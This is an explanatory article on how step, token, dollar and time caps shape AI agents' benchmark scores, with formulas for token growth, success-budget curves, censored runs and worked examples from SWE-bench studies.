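# How AI agents' success on benchmarks depends on their step, cost and time budgets

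## Agents, benchmarks and the limits placed on a run

An AI agent is a language model (a program that reads and produces text) running in a loop. The model outputs an action, receives the result and repeats until it signals that the work is finished. Software companies use agents to write and repair code. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether a solution counts. An agent may never stop on its own, so whoever runs a benchmark has to limit its actions, text, spending or time. The score depends on this limit as well as on the model, and the limit matters much more on some benchmarks than on others.

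### The agent loop

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program shows the wrong month for any date on the 31st, and a programmer gives an agent the report and the program's source code. The model searches for the function that computes months and opens the file that the search returns. It writes a small test that reproduces the fault, changes two lines and runs all the tests. An older test now fails, so the model corrects the change, runs the tests again and submits. A step, which some researchers call a turn, is one model action and the environment's response, so this attempt took eight steps. The complete attempt, from the first step until the agent stops, is a run, also commonly called a trajectory.

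The model only reads and writes text. The scaffold is the software around it that carries out the searches and edits, keeps the history and enforces the limits. A scaffold can be very small. exe.dev, a company that builds a coding agent, has published a working loop of about ten lines that sends the conversation to the model, carries out the tool calls it returns, sends back the results and repeats. *More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2026) used a scaffold with three tools: a file editor, a command shell and a "task_done" tool that the model calls to end the run.

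Models read and write text in tokens, units that are usually shorter than a word. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates in its price list, *Pricing*, that an average 10-kilobyte web page is about 2,500 tokens, or roughly four characters per token. The context window is the most text a model can take in at one call, and on most of Anthropic's recent models it holds a million tokens. This limit matters for agents because the model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the whole history at every step, including the bug report, the opened files, the test output and the model's earlier actions. When the history gets too long, many scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the older steps with a summary.

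### What the benchmarks ask of an agent

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 problem reports from 12 popular Python projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, the agent receives the code as it stood just before a human developer's fix and must change it so that it passes the tests that came with that fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 of these problems that people have checked. These tasks are longer than the calendar example. Gao and Peng report medians of 41 to 58 steps per task for five leading agents, with some tasks taking more than 175.

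SWE-Bench Pro uses the same format, a code repository plus hidden tests, but is designed for longer software tasks. Its public set has 731 problems. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent must carry out by typing commands into a terminal. Each task has its own prepared environment, tests and time limit.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a suite of over a hundred self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can check the result of each task. The suite is distinctive because METR knows roughly how long each task takes a person, mostly from paying skilled professionals to do them. METR can therefore express an agent's ability as a time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate.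 To find it, METR fits a curve of success probability against human task length and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% (or 80%).

A time horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, not by how long the agent works. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The 50% is an average across tasks, and GPT-5's success rate varied widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

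### Four kinds of limit

A run's budget is the steps, tokens, money or time it may use, and a cap is a budget enforced by stopping the run. *Setting Limits*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its evaluation software Inspect, recommends caps for practical reasons, because a model can get stuck on a task it cannot realistically finish and a single command can hang indefinitely. Inspect supports caps on all four quantities. These caps are not interchangeable, because each leaves something unlimited that the others restrict.

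A step cap limits the number of calls to the model, but not how much the model thinks within a call, how many tools it uses at once, or how long those tools run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), also from AISI, allowed up to 16,000 tokens of thinking per call, set separately from the budget for the whole run. At that limit, a 50-step cap would allow 800,000 tokens of thinking, while a model that barely thinks could use all 50 steps with only a few thousand. Scaffolds also differ in what they count. Inspect has separate turn and message limits because one call can produce several messages, so "30 messages" may be 15 steps or fewer.

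A token cap limits the total amount of text but lets the model divide it into many short steps or a few long ones. It doesn't limit time, since a test suite that runs for an hour may return only ten lines. Caps also differ in which tokens they count. By default, Inspect counts all tokens, including the history that the model rereads at each step, but an evaluator can choose to count only output or a weighted mix of input and output. Two studies that both report "a million tokens" may therefore have allowed very different amounts of work.

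A dollar cap limits what the person paying cares about, but the number of tokens it buys depends on prices, which change. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, so a dollar buys nearly four times as much text from the newer model. OpenAI promises its promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol only until 21 November 2026. Readers of an old study need the prices it used to tell how much work its dollar cap allowed.

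The time a run takes depends on the provider's speed. METR declines to publish how long its agents take because the figure varies greatly with the company serving the model and the exact setup. Anthropic's "fast mode" produces output from the same model up to 2.5 times faster, at double the price. Switching it on lets an agent do more within a time limit but halves the number of tokens it can buy within a cost limit. Inspect's "working limit" makes runs more comparable by leaving out time spent waiting for a busy provider, but it does not correct for how fast the model writes once a request has gone through.

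In practice, evaluators combine caps, and the run ends when the agent reaches any one of them. If a benchmark has a generous token budget but a short time limit, the time limit constrains the agent, even if the benchmark's description emphasizes tokens.

### How steps turn into tokens

Since the history goes back to the model at every step, long runs use far more text than their step counts suggest. Assume that each step adds g tokens to the history: the model's action plus whatever the tool returns. The model then reads g tokens at step 1, 2g at step 2, and so on up to Ng at step N. The sum is

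g + 2g + … + Ng = gN(N+1)/2.

With g = 500, a run of 50 steps reads about 0.64 million tokens, and a run of 250 steps reads about 15.7 million, almost 25 times as many.

Published SWE-Bench Pro results use caps of 50 to 250 steps. To convert these caps to tokens, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI recorded how many tokens their own agents had used when each step limit would have applied. The agents had used 473,000 tokens at 50 steps and about 16 million at 250. With a value of 500, the formula fits the 250-step figure well but overestimates the 50-step figure by about a third, so token use in their data grew slightly faster with the number of steps than the formula predicts.

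The value of g varies between agents. In exe.dev's records of its own agent's conversations, the median call added about 285 tokens of input and 100 of output, which would put g near 400, though the spread was wide. The totals in Gao and Peng imply a higher value. Their Claude 4 Sonnet agent, which had no step limit, took 57 steps and read 1.86 million tokens per task on average, which gives a g of about 1,100. That estimate is somewhat too high, partly because a few very long runs account for a disproportionate share of the tokens read, and partly because each step also resends the instructions and tool descriptions at the start of the history. Anyone converting a step cap into tokens should measure g on their own scaffold, because doubling g doubles the estimate.

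By the same formula, the number of steps a run can take grows with the square root of its token cap, so a cap ten times larger allows about three times as many steps. When Epoch AI timed SWE-bench Verified, it limited each task to 300,000 tokens, summed over every request. With g = 500, a run reaches that limit at about step 34, which is fewer steps than the median Gao and Peng found for leading agents.

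Compaction, which replaces the history with a summary, eventually slows the growth in total tokens read. In AISI's setup it began when the history passed 130,000 tokens, which happens around step 260 at 500 tokens per step. After that, the model never reads much more than 130,000 tokens in a step, so the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. However, the summary may leave out a detail the model needs.

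### What re-reading costs

Providers store the intermediate work from text the model has just processed (prompt caching) and charge less when that text is repeated. OpenAI takes up to 95% off the normal input price, and Anthropic takes 90% to 97.5% off, depending on the model. The table below applies Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5 to the same hypothetical run, assuming that 100 of the 500 new tokens per step are the model's output and that the stored text never expires.

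| Steps | Tokens read | Cost with no discount | Cost with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.64 million | $2.65 | $0.35 |
| 150 | 5.7 million | $22.95 | $1.79 |
| 250 | 15.7 million | $63.25 | $4.24 |

Going from 50 steps to 250 multiplies tokens by nearly 25 and the discounted cost by about 12. On these assumptions, $2 pays for about 160 steps with the discount and 43 without it. The discount shrinks the quadratic term but doesn't remove it, so re-reading still makes up most of the cost in a long enough run. In one ordinary programming session that exe.dev analysed, with repeated text at a tenth of the input price, re-reading made up half the cost by the time the history reached 27,500 tokens and 87% by the end.

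Because of price rules, which of two models is cheaper can change as a session gets longer. Alderson, in *Watch out for cache read costs*, priced a hypothetical session that starts with 60,000 tokens and adds 5,500 per step. At 20 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $2.16 and Claude Opus 5 cost $2.32. At 100 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $36.20 and Claude Opus 5 cost $21.34, largely because OpenAI charges more for calls above 272,000 input tokens. These figures are calculations on a personal blog, not measured bills, and they assume that every repeated token gets the cache discount. The reversal still follows directly from the price rules, so a comparison of two agents under the same money cap can depend on how long the tasks are.

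### Ability or budget

Suppose the calendar agent has a cap of six steps. It finds the fault, changes the code, sees the older test fail and corrects its change, but reaches the cap before it can rerun the tests or submit. Inspect scores whatever the agent has produced so far instead of treating this as an error, and according to its manual the result is nearly always "incorrect". The benchmark score therefore combines this agent with one that misunderstood the bug and submitted a wrong fix at step four, and with another that was making no progress and would have failed even with six hundred steps.

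Readers often cannot find out what limits the agents ran under. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of scores on five benchmarks, including developers' own reports and public leaderboards, and found no token limit stated in 42 of them, no time limit in 47 and no step limit in 57. Some of those evaluations may have had no such limits, but readers cannot tell, so they also cannot tell whether an agent that failed lacked the ability or ran out of budget.

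## How to measure success as a function of budget

An evaluator can find out how much a limit matters by plotting a success-budget curve, which shows the share of tasks solved at each of many budgets. One batch of long runs is enough to draw the curve if the evaluator logs when each run succeeded and why it stopped.

### From runs to a curve

The unit on the horizontal axis should be dollars if the reader is deciding how much to spend, and steps if the reader is comparing results with a leaderboard that caps steps. Logging steps, tokens, cost and time costs almost nothing extra and lets the evaluator redraw the curve in another unit later. In a July 2026 note on ways to measure agents' capability, METR recommends counting every cost of the work, such as the experiments an agent runs, and not only the model's tokens.

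The evaluator then runs each task several times with a cap well above the budgets of interest. At AISI, McFadyen and colleagues used five runs per task and caps between 5 million and 100 million tokens. The evaluator also has to score the agent's work during the run to learn when it first succeeds. In AISI's main experiment, agents could submit up to 999 times per run, and the researchers scored every submission. If a benchmark accepts only one submission, the log records only when the agent chose to submit, which may be long after it had a working solution.

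AISI's estimator turns these records into a curve. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens run i had used when it first succeeded. The run counts as 0 at every budget below κᵢ and as 1 from there on:

Sᵢ(t) = 1 if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

A run that never succeeds counts as 0 throughout. The curve is the average over all N runs:

y(t) = [S₁(t) + … + S_N(t)] / N.

Suppose five runs are each capped at 10 million tokens. Four succeed, at 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 8 million tokens, and the fifth fails. At 1 million tokens, two runs have succeeded, so the success rate y is 40%. It rises to 60% at 4 million and 80% at 10 million.

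The rule works less well for tasks with partial credit. AISI's version counts a run as zero until it reaches its best score, and gives it that score from then on. A run that scored 0.50 at 1 million tokens and 0.55 at 9 million would count as 0 until 9 million. Using the best score so far at each budget avoids this.

Averaging over tasks also hides how success varies between them. An average success rate of 50% at a given budget could mean that the agent solves every task half the time, or that it always solves half the tasks and never the others. METR argues in its note that one overall success rate is adequate if every task is equally valuable or if all agents find the same tasks hard. Otherwise, the evaluator needs to keep the curves for individual tasks.

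### The slope at the cap

McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a curve is still rising at its right-hand edge with

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2).

The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. A doubling is about 0.301 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so dividing by log₁₀(2) converts the gain into percentage points per tenfold increase. The AISI team treats anything under 1 point as weak remaining growth, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

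In the example, y is 80% at 10 million tokens and 60% at 5 million, so the slope is 20/0.301, or about 66 points per tenfold increase. The slope can't be extrapolated over another tenfold increase, which would take success to 146%. It is also sensitive to individual runs, and would have been zero if the fourth run had succeeded at 4.9 million tokens instead of 8 million.

With N runs, each success in the last doubling of the budget adds about 332/N points to the slope. For 100 tasks with five runs each, that is 0.7 points, so two late successes are enough to raise the slope above the 1-point line. AISI's subset of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath has only 12 tasks. With five runs each, a single late success gives a slope of 5.5, and the slope cannot take any value between zero and 5.5. The 1-point convention therefore means little unless the curve is based on at least several hundred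 runs.

### Reading short budgets off long runs

The five-run curve gives success at 1 million tokens for an agent that had 10 million available. The alternative is to rerun the tasks with an actual cap of 1 million. According to METR's note, the two designs are comparable only if each run depends on the past and not on expectations about the future. If the agent that repaired the calendar program had known it had only six steps, it might have skipped writing a test to reproduce the fault and submitted in time, but the log of its eight-step run doesn't show what it would have done.

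Some agents seem to adapt to their budget more than others. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a standard scaffold. It averaged 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of 100, and its accuracy barely changed. The two designs would give roughly the same results for this agent, although a budget of 30 hardly constrains an agent that uses only about 14 searches. The agents in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) were trained with stated budgets and made more calls per step when the step budget was tighter. Estimating their success on a short step budget from a long run would probably give too low a figure.

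Stronger models may not adapt better. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five frontier agents predicted how much more budget they would need, and found a correlation of only about 0.35 between this ability and the agents' general strength. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from five agents, but it gives little reason to infer one ability from the other.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of assigned caps so far, though it used small tasks. A compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model, tried to repair 136 short faulty Python programs, with four runs per program in each condition. The main cap was 1,532 tokens, twice as many as a fairly long first attempt used. The table shows the five conditions.

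| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap except a hidden 40,000-token ceiling | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap enforced, agent not told | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap enforced, unrelated sentence added | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap enforced, agent told | 57.9% | 609 |

Enforcing the cap lowered success by 20 percentage points. Telling the agent about the cap recovered 4.4 of those points, but putting an unrelated sentence in the prompt recovered 7.2. Compared with that control, stating the budget changed success by −2.8 points (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7). When the budget was stated but not enforced, 121 of 544 runs still continued to the hidden ceiling, compared with 136 when no budget was stated. This model made little use of the information, so long runs would probably give a reasonable estimate of its success at shorter budgets. This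 may not hold for frontier models on tasks that take hours, where there is much more to plan.

METR's note recommends telling agents both their budget and the scoring rule, though it says the size of the effect is unclear. The Qwen result suggests that evaluators need a control prompt of similar length when they test the effect of stating a budget.

Cost is a weaker reason to rely on long runs alone than it may seem. If the highest cap is 10 million tokens, repeating each run at 5, 2.5 and 1.25 million adds at most 8.75 million tokens, so a series of halved caps less than doubles the maximum cost. A cheaper option is to draw the curve from long runs, then rerun the tasks at one short cap and tell the agent about it. If the new point falls on the curve, long runs alone are probably enough for that agent and benchmark.

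### SceneActBench

*SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied the long-run design to agents that work in the 3D modelling program Blender. The agents place furniture, find camera positions, animate objects and rebuild rooms to match images or video. The researchers tested eleven configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, and scored checkpoints of their work at nominal budgets from 10 to 150 steps.

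Between those two budgets, the overall score rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points out of 100, depending on the configuration. Even the smallest gain is larger than the 11.6-point gap between first and last place on the benchmark's main leaderboard, where agents get 30 to 80 steps depending on the task. The ranking of the configurations also changed as the budget grew.

The gains varied greatly by task. Scores for finding the camera position rose by 51.3 points on average, while scores for animating doors and drawers changed by between −3.0 and +6.1 points. Scores can fall because they measure the scene at the checkpoint, and an agent can make a nearly correct scene worse. AISI's estimate never falls as the budget grows, because it still counts a success after the agent has achieved it. The camera prompt contains no step limit, so the 10-step score for that task measures an agent that had not been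 told it had ten steps.

Zhao and colleagues ran each configuration only once per case, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, the leader at the standard budget, came first in only 64% of their random resamples of the cases, and the resampling did not account for variation between repeated runs. The rise in the overall score is better supported because all eleven configurations show it.

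A success-budget curve has to compare the same agent on the same tasks at different budgets. Comparing different agents by the share of the budget they used can wrongly suggest that extra steps hurt. Across the eleven configurations in SceneActBench, that share had a correlation of −0.68 with overall score. Claude Opus 4.6 used 83% of its steps and scored 48.9, while GPT-5.4 at medium effort used 33% and scored 48.7. Yet each configuration scored higher at 150 steps than at 10. Comparing one agent's runs on different tasks can mislead in the same way, because hard tasks tend to produce long, unsuccessful runs.

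Measuring success as a function of budget also requires keeping the scaffold fixed, because the same step cap allows different amounts of work in different scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 5's overall score fell from 39.5 to 34.6 when it ran in Anthropic's own Claude Code scaffold with the same step limits.

### Runs that the cap stopped

If the log for the fifth run in the example contains only "failed", nobody can tell whether the agent gave a wrong answer or was still working when it was stopped at 10 million tokens. If it was still working, the run is a cut-off failure. It might have succeeded with more budget, so the success rate with an unlimited budget is between 80% and 100%.

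In the Qwen experiment, when Nabi and colleagues enforced the cap without telling the agent, 253 of 544 runs ended at the cap and 253 failed. Without the cap, 109 more runs succeeded, so the cap probably caused a little over 40% of the failures. Most of the other failed runs would have failed even with 40,000 tokens. A capped run's log doesn't show whether the run would have succeeded without the cap, so Nabi and colleagues needed a second set of runs to estimate how many failures the cap caused.

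Statisticians call an observation censored if it ends before its outcome is known. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this idea to a 20-step exercise in which an agent ends its participation by making a claim. It records the step at which each agent does so and treats agents that reach step 20 without making a claim as censored. It analyzes the results with Kaplan–Meier curves, which are standard in medical trials, where patients also leave a study at different times.

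The choice of method matters when unsuccessful runs stop at different points. Suppose a server failure ended the fifth run at 2 million tokens. The first two successes still put the curve at 40%, and two runs remain under observation. When one of them succeeds at 3 million tokens, the unsolved share halves from 60% to 30%, so the estimate rises to 70%, whereas simple counting gives 60%. The other succeeds at 8 million, which raises the estimate to 100%. If every unsuccessful run continues to the same cap, the two methods agree at all budgets below it.

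This correction is valid only if the reason for stopping gives no extra information about how the run would have ended. A server failure usually meets this condition. A run in which the agent gave up or submitted a wrong answer at 2 million tokens is a failure, and treating it as censored would turn an 80% success rate into 100%. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) similarly treats runs as censored when they reach a step budget fixed in advance, but not when they end because the software could not parse the model's output, since a badly formatted answer is a failure of the agent. Stopping runs early because they look hopeless also violates the condition.

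Mixing units can break it less visibly. If the cap is in tokens but the horizontal axis shows steps, agents that write more per step reach the cap after fewer steps, and they may be writing more because the task is hard. It is safest to plot the curve in the unit of the cap that stopped the runs. If a run stops by accident, repeating it is simpler than any correction. McFadyen and colleagues repeated the run whenever a single model call exceeded 90 minutes.

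Researchers should also record the exact rule for enforcing a cap. Nabi and colleagues blocked any call that might not leave room for 512 tokens of output, so under the 1,532-token cap, a call could start only if past use plus its own input totaled at most 1,020 tokens. If a response arrived after the cap, they ended the run without testing its program, even though it might have been correct.

### Which submission counts

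AISI's estimator counts a run as solved if any submission was correct. This suits a user who has a test that can identify the correct submission. A user without one will probably take the last submission, which may be wrong even if an earlier one was right. As a check, McFadyen and colleagues also scored runs without feedback by their first or last submission. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on the medical benchmark HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Solve rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because agents kept their correct answers.

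Agents that delay submitting their work until they near the limit cause a different error. If an agent has working code at 2 million tokens but keeps checking it and submits at 9 million, a curve based on submissions places the success at 9 million, so it understates success at small budgets and exaggerates the slope at the cap. Evaluators can avoid this by saving the agent's files at regular intervals and scoring them afterwards, as Zhao and colleagues did with their 3D scenes. Scoring takes few resources where a program can run the tests, but METR warns in its note that intermediate results are difficult to measure where verification takes many.

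### How many runs

Five runs of one task give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate on it. If the agent solves the task half the time, the estimate has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Averaging over many tasks reduces the error, but repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about the benchmark as a whole. Nabi and colleagues therefore calculated uncertainty intervals by resampling whole tasks, with all their runs.

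Capped runs may need more repeats than uncapped ones. In the Qwen experiment, the variance in outcomes between runs of the same task was about 1.5 times as high with a cap as without one, partly because outcomes vary more when the success rate is near 50% than when it is near 75%.

When every point on a success curve comes from the same long runs, a lucky batch raises much of the curve together. Estimates of the difference in success between budgets are therefore often more precise than estimates of the success rate at each budget. With a separate batch of runs at each cap, luck varies from point to point, and the curve can dip at a higher budget by chance.

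### Summaries other than the score at one budget

A curve is awkward to put in a leaderboard, and METR's note describes several ways to reduce it to a single number. The table shows four of them applied to the five-run example.

| Summary | Reading in the example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | 40% at 1 million tokens, 80% at 10 million | Leaves out gains beyond that budget |
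| Score at the plateau | None, since the slope is still 66 points | The curve may never flatten |
| Spending needed for a fixed score | 3 million tokens for 50%, no value for 90% | The agent may never reach the target |
| Returns to spending | 40 points from a tenfold increase | Depends on the range of budgets |

If the curve is nearly flat, a single score at any reasonable budget is enough. A fixed budget can also help on easy benchmarks by keeping scores low enough to tell agents apart. METR's note cites AISI work in which removing a 2.5-million-token cap pushed success rates so high that time horizons became impossible to calculate.

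The spending needed to reach a fixed score is a natural measure of falling costs. It would fully describe progress if each new model did the same things as the last one for, say, a third of the money. In its note, METR doubts that this is the usual pattern, because new models also seem to reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price.

If success rises by a constant number of percentage points for each tenfold increase in budget, that number summarizes the returns to spending. If each tenfold increase instead multiplies the score by a constant factor, the summary is an elasticity, the change in the logarithm of the score divided by the change in the logarithm of spending. For example, a score that rises from 40% to 80% over a tenfold increase in budget has an elasticity of 0.30. A success rate can't keep growing by a constant factor because it can't exceed 100%,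 so the elasticity suits open-ended scores, such as how much faster an agent makes a program.

A buyer who can put a value on success may prefer to subtract the cost from that value and compare agents at their best budgets. METR's note also covers measures that compare an agent with people. One is the expenditure horizon, the highest spending level at which the agent still does at least as well as people given the same money.

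The choice of summary metric can change which agent looks better. Dividing tokens by successes in the Qwen experiment gives 13,720 tokens per solved task without the cap and 1,179 with it. By that measure the capped agent is almost twelve times as efficient, although its success rate is 20 percentage points lower. It may be the better choice for someone with a large supply of easy bugs and a test for each, but if the goal is to find out whether the model can repair a particular program, the result under the tight cap would be wrong about one time in five.

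## Step and cost limits on SWE-bench

When researchers let agents run on SWE-bench without a limit, many of the longest runs succeeded. Earlier results had suggested that larger budgets would add little, because agents seemed to solve a task quickly or not at all. Some of the remaining failures would persist under any budget, because the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions to those tasks.

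### The $4 cap in SWE-agent

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a small set of commands for searching, viewing and editing files and ran it on all 2,294 SWE-bench tasks. Their funds were limited, so they capped spending at $4 per task. If a run exceeded the cap, the scaffold submitted whatever edits the agent had made. The agent solved 286 tasks, or 12.5%. The best earlier system, which could not interact with the code, had solved 3.8%.

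Yang and colleagues observed that their agent's successful runs were shorter and cheaper than its unsuccessful ones. Successful runs had a median cost of $1.21 and a median length of 12 steps, while unsuccessful runs averaged $2.52 and 21 steps. Comparing a median with a mean can overstate the gap, because a few expensive runs can pull a mean well above the median. The mean cost of a solved task was $1.59, so failures cost about 1.6 times as much as successes on average. The gap may be wider, since the comparison seems to leave out runs that used up the $4 budget.

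The agent submitted 93.0% of its solved tasks before the money ran out, compared with 69.0% of all tasks. Yang and colleagues concluded that a higher cap was unlikely to improve performance substantially. Their percentages translate into approximately these counts:

| How the run ended | Runs | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent submitted within $4 | 1,583 | 266 | 17% |
| Run reached $4 | 711 | 20 | 3% |

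About 691 of the 2,008 failures, roughly a third, were therefore cut-off failures.

### Why short successes prove little

The 3% in the table is the share of unfinished edits that happened to pass the tests when the budget ran out. It doesn't measure how many of those runs would have succeeded with a budget of $8.

Suppose an agent with no step limit solves five tasks, at steps 8, 12, 18, 30 and 45. With a cap of 20 steps, its log would show three successes averaging about 13 steps and two failures at 20 steps. The agent appears to succeed quickly and fail slowly because the cap stopped it before it could finish the two longest tasks.

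With a higher cap, SWE-agent's score could have been anywhere from its actual 12.5%, if none of the cut-off runs had gone on to succeed, to 42.6%, if all of them had. If they had succeeded as often as the runs that finished, the score would have been 16.8%, about a third more solved tasks. The conclusion that a larger budget would add little therefore depends on the cut-off runs being much less likely to succeed than the runs that finished.

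Yang and colleagues found that even when the agent chose to submit, earlier submissions were more likely to be correct. An attempt to edit a file eventually worked 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one edit had failed. Yang and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to sort 248 failures from a 300-task subset by cause. It attributed 23.4% to chains of failed edits and 52.0% to fixes that were wrong or too narrow. A higher cap would not help an agent that had already chosen to submit a wrong fix.

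The cap's effect also depended on the scaffold, and a better tool can remove some of the apparent need for a larger budget. In one version, the search tool showed matches one at a time, and the agent tended to page through all of them, which could use up its budget or its context window. That version solved 12.0% of the subset, compared with 15.7% with no search tool and 18.0% with a tool that listed the matches in a short summary.

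The conclusion was reasonable for GPT-4 Turbo in that scaffold, but it doesn't apply to agents that work for longer. The leading agents that Gao and Peng examined had median step counts of 41 to 58, compared with 12 for SWE-agent's successful runs.

### How later evaluators chose their caps

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Benchmark*, which compared ten models in the SWE-agent scaffold, capped runs at 150 steps. Vals AI set the cap by taking the step count of the longest successful run on the 42 SWE-bench Verified tasks that should take a person one to four hours, then adding a buffer of 150%. If the buffer was 150% of that count, added on top of it, the longest successful run took 60 steps.

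This method is better than picking a round number because it leaves room above the longest known success. However, it relies only on successful runs. If the trial runs were also capped, they would miss slow successes too. The limit also becomes outdated when a new model works for longer. Gao and Peng saw leading agents take more than 175 steps on some tasks, but those agents ran in other scaffolds, where a step may cover a different amount of work.

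Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, stopped runs at 250 steps or two hours and gave no reason for either number. They ran up to 30 tasks in parallel, so how much an agent could do in two hours probably depended on how busy the machines were. Their time budget also led them to leave out some models, including DeepSeek's, because trial runs took too long.

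*SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) capped the SWE-agent scaffold at $1 per task to imitate the financial pressure on a real team. A cap set in dollars is sensible for measuring what a team can get for that money, but it restricts some models far more than others. *EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ran Trae Agent with DeepSeek-V3.2, and each task took about 10 million input tokens and cost 34 cents. Gao and Peng's Claude 4 Sonnet agent, which had no budget limit, used less than a fifth as many input tokens per task but cost $5.85, partly because they had switched off the discount for repeated text. SWE-agent's old $4 cap would have stopped many of the Claude runs but probably very few of the DeepSeek ones.

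### Running without a step limit

Gao and Peng first ran three models without a step limit, once on each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so their logs record how the long runs ended. The sample had the same mix of projects as the full benchmark. They then reran the tasks with step caps at the 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of each model's own unlimited run lengths. After every step, the scaffold displayed the number of remaining steps to the capped agents.

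| Cap | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 solved, $585 | 63 solved, $408 | 62 solved, $322 |
| 75th percentile | 71 solved, $447 | 65 solved, $129 | 57 solved, $198 |
| 50th percentile | 63 solved, $384 | 52 solved, $82 | 57 solved, $163 |
| 25th percentile | 60 solved, $313 | 26 solved, $51 | 49 solved, $120 |

Claude's three caps were about 64, 52 and 44 steps. Across all three models, the number of solved tasks fell from 200 out of 300 without a cap to 193, 172 and 135 under the three caps.

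Gao and Peng call the 75th percentile a "sweet spot" because a limit set there cut costs by 24% to 68% and lost few solved tasks. The savings are large because a few very long runs account for much of the cost. Gemini's cost fell by 68%, although its total steps fell by only 28%, because long runs resend the longest histories and Google charged twice as much per input token for prompts above 200,000 tokens.

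The small differences in solved tasks are less certain, because each agent ran only once per task. Gao and Peng suggest that Gemini's two extra successes came from a moderate sense of urgency. In their example, the capped agent fixed a bug in 35 steps, while the unlimited agent misread an error message and was still wrong after 82. When they repeated that task ten times in each condition, the capped agent solved it eight times and the unlimited agent four times, a difference that is not statistically significant. The loss at the 25th percentile is much too large to be luck, especially for Gemini, which produced no fix on 63 of the 100 tasks.

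Whether the 75th percentile is the right cap depends on its purpose. Without the cap, Claude solved four more tasks for an extra $138, or about $35 each, compared with an average of $7.80 across all the tasks it solved without a cap. Someone paying for routine bug fixes might reasonably keep the cap, but a score meant to show what Claude can do should include those four tasks.

### How the long runs ended

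Gao and Peng also used the unlimited logs to calculate what each agent would have scored if a step cap had stopped it without warning. They counted a task as failed if the agent took more steps than the cap allowed. Subtracting these scores from the unlimited ones gives the number of successful runs that exceeded the cap.

| Cap applied to the unlimited logs | Runs longer than the cap | Of these, solved |
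|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile | 74 of 300 | 29 (39%) |
| 50th percentile | 145 of 300 | 75 (52%) |
| 25th percentile | 217 of 300 | 132 (61%) |

Long runs failed more often, but many still succeeded. The agents solved 76% of the tasks in runs below the 75th percentile of length and 39% in the longest quarter, where Claude solved 12 out of 25. An evaluator who had stopped these longest runs without warning would have recorded 29 solvable tasks as failures. The log would then have contained only short successes and long failures, as SWE-agent's did.

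This is the best evidence here against treating cut-off runs as hopeless. It comes from single runs on 100 tasks, so a repeat might give a somewhat different share. But the 39% would become negligible only if nearly all of those 29 successes were flukes.

The agents did much better under a real cap with reminders than these logs would predict. At the 25th percentile, Claude's predicted score was 24%, but it scored 60% under the real cap. Nabi and colleagues had earlier found that telling a small open model its token budget made little difference on short programs. Claude's tasks were much longer, and it seems to have changed how it worked.

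The 36-point gap probably overstates how much it changed. In the unlimited logs, a run counts as solved only when the agent submits. This understates success under a short cap, because a reminder, or a scaffold that submits unfinished work automatically, could have saved a working fix that the agent was still testing. Gao and Peng also allowed up to three attempts when an agent produced no fix, which could help only agents actually running under a cap. They did not test a real cap without reminders, so their data cannot separate these effects.

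### Granting extra steps

Gao and Peng also tried starting the agent with the 50th-percentile cap and extending it to the 75th if the agent ran out of steps. This cost 12% to 24% less than a fixed cap at the 75th percentile, and the three models together solved the same number of tasks, 193.

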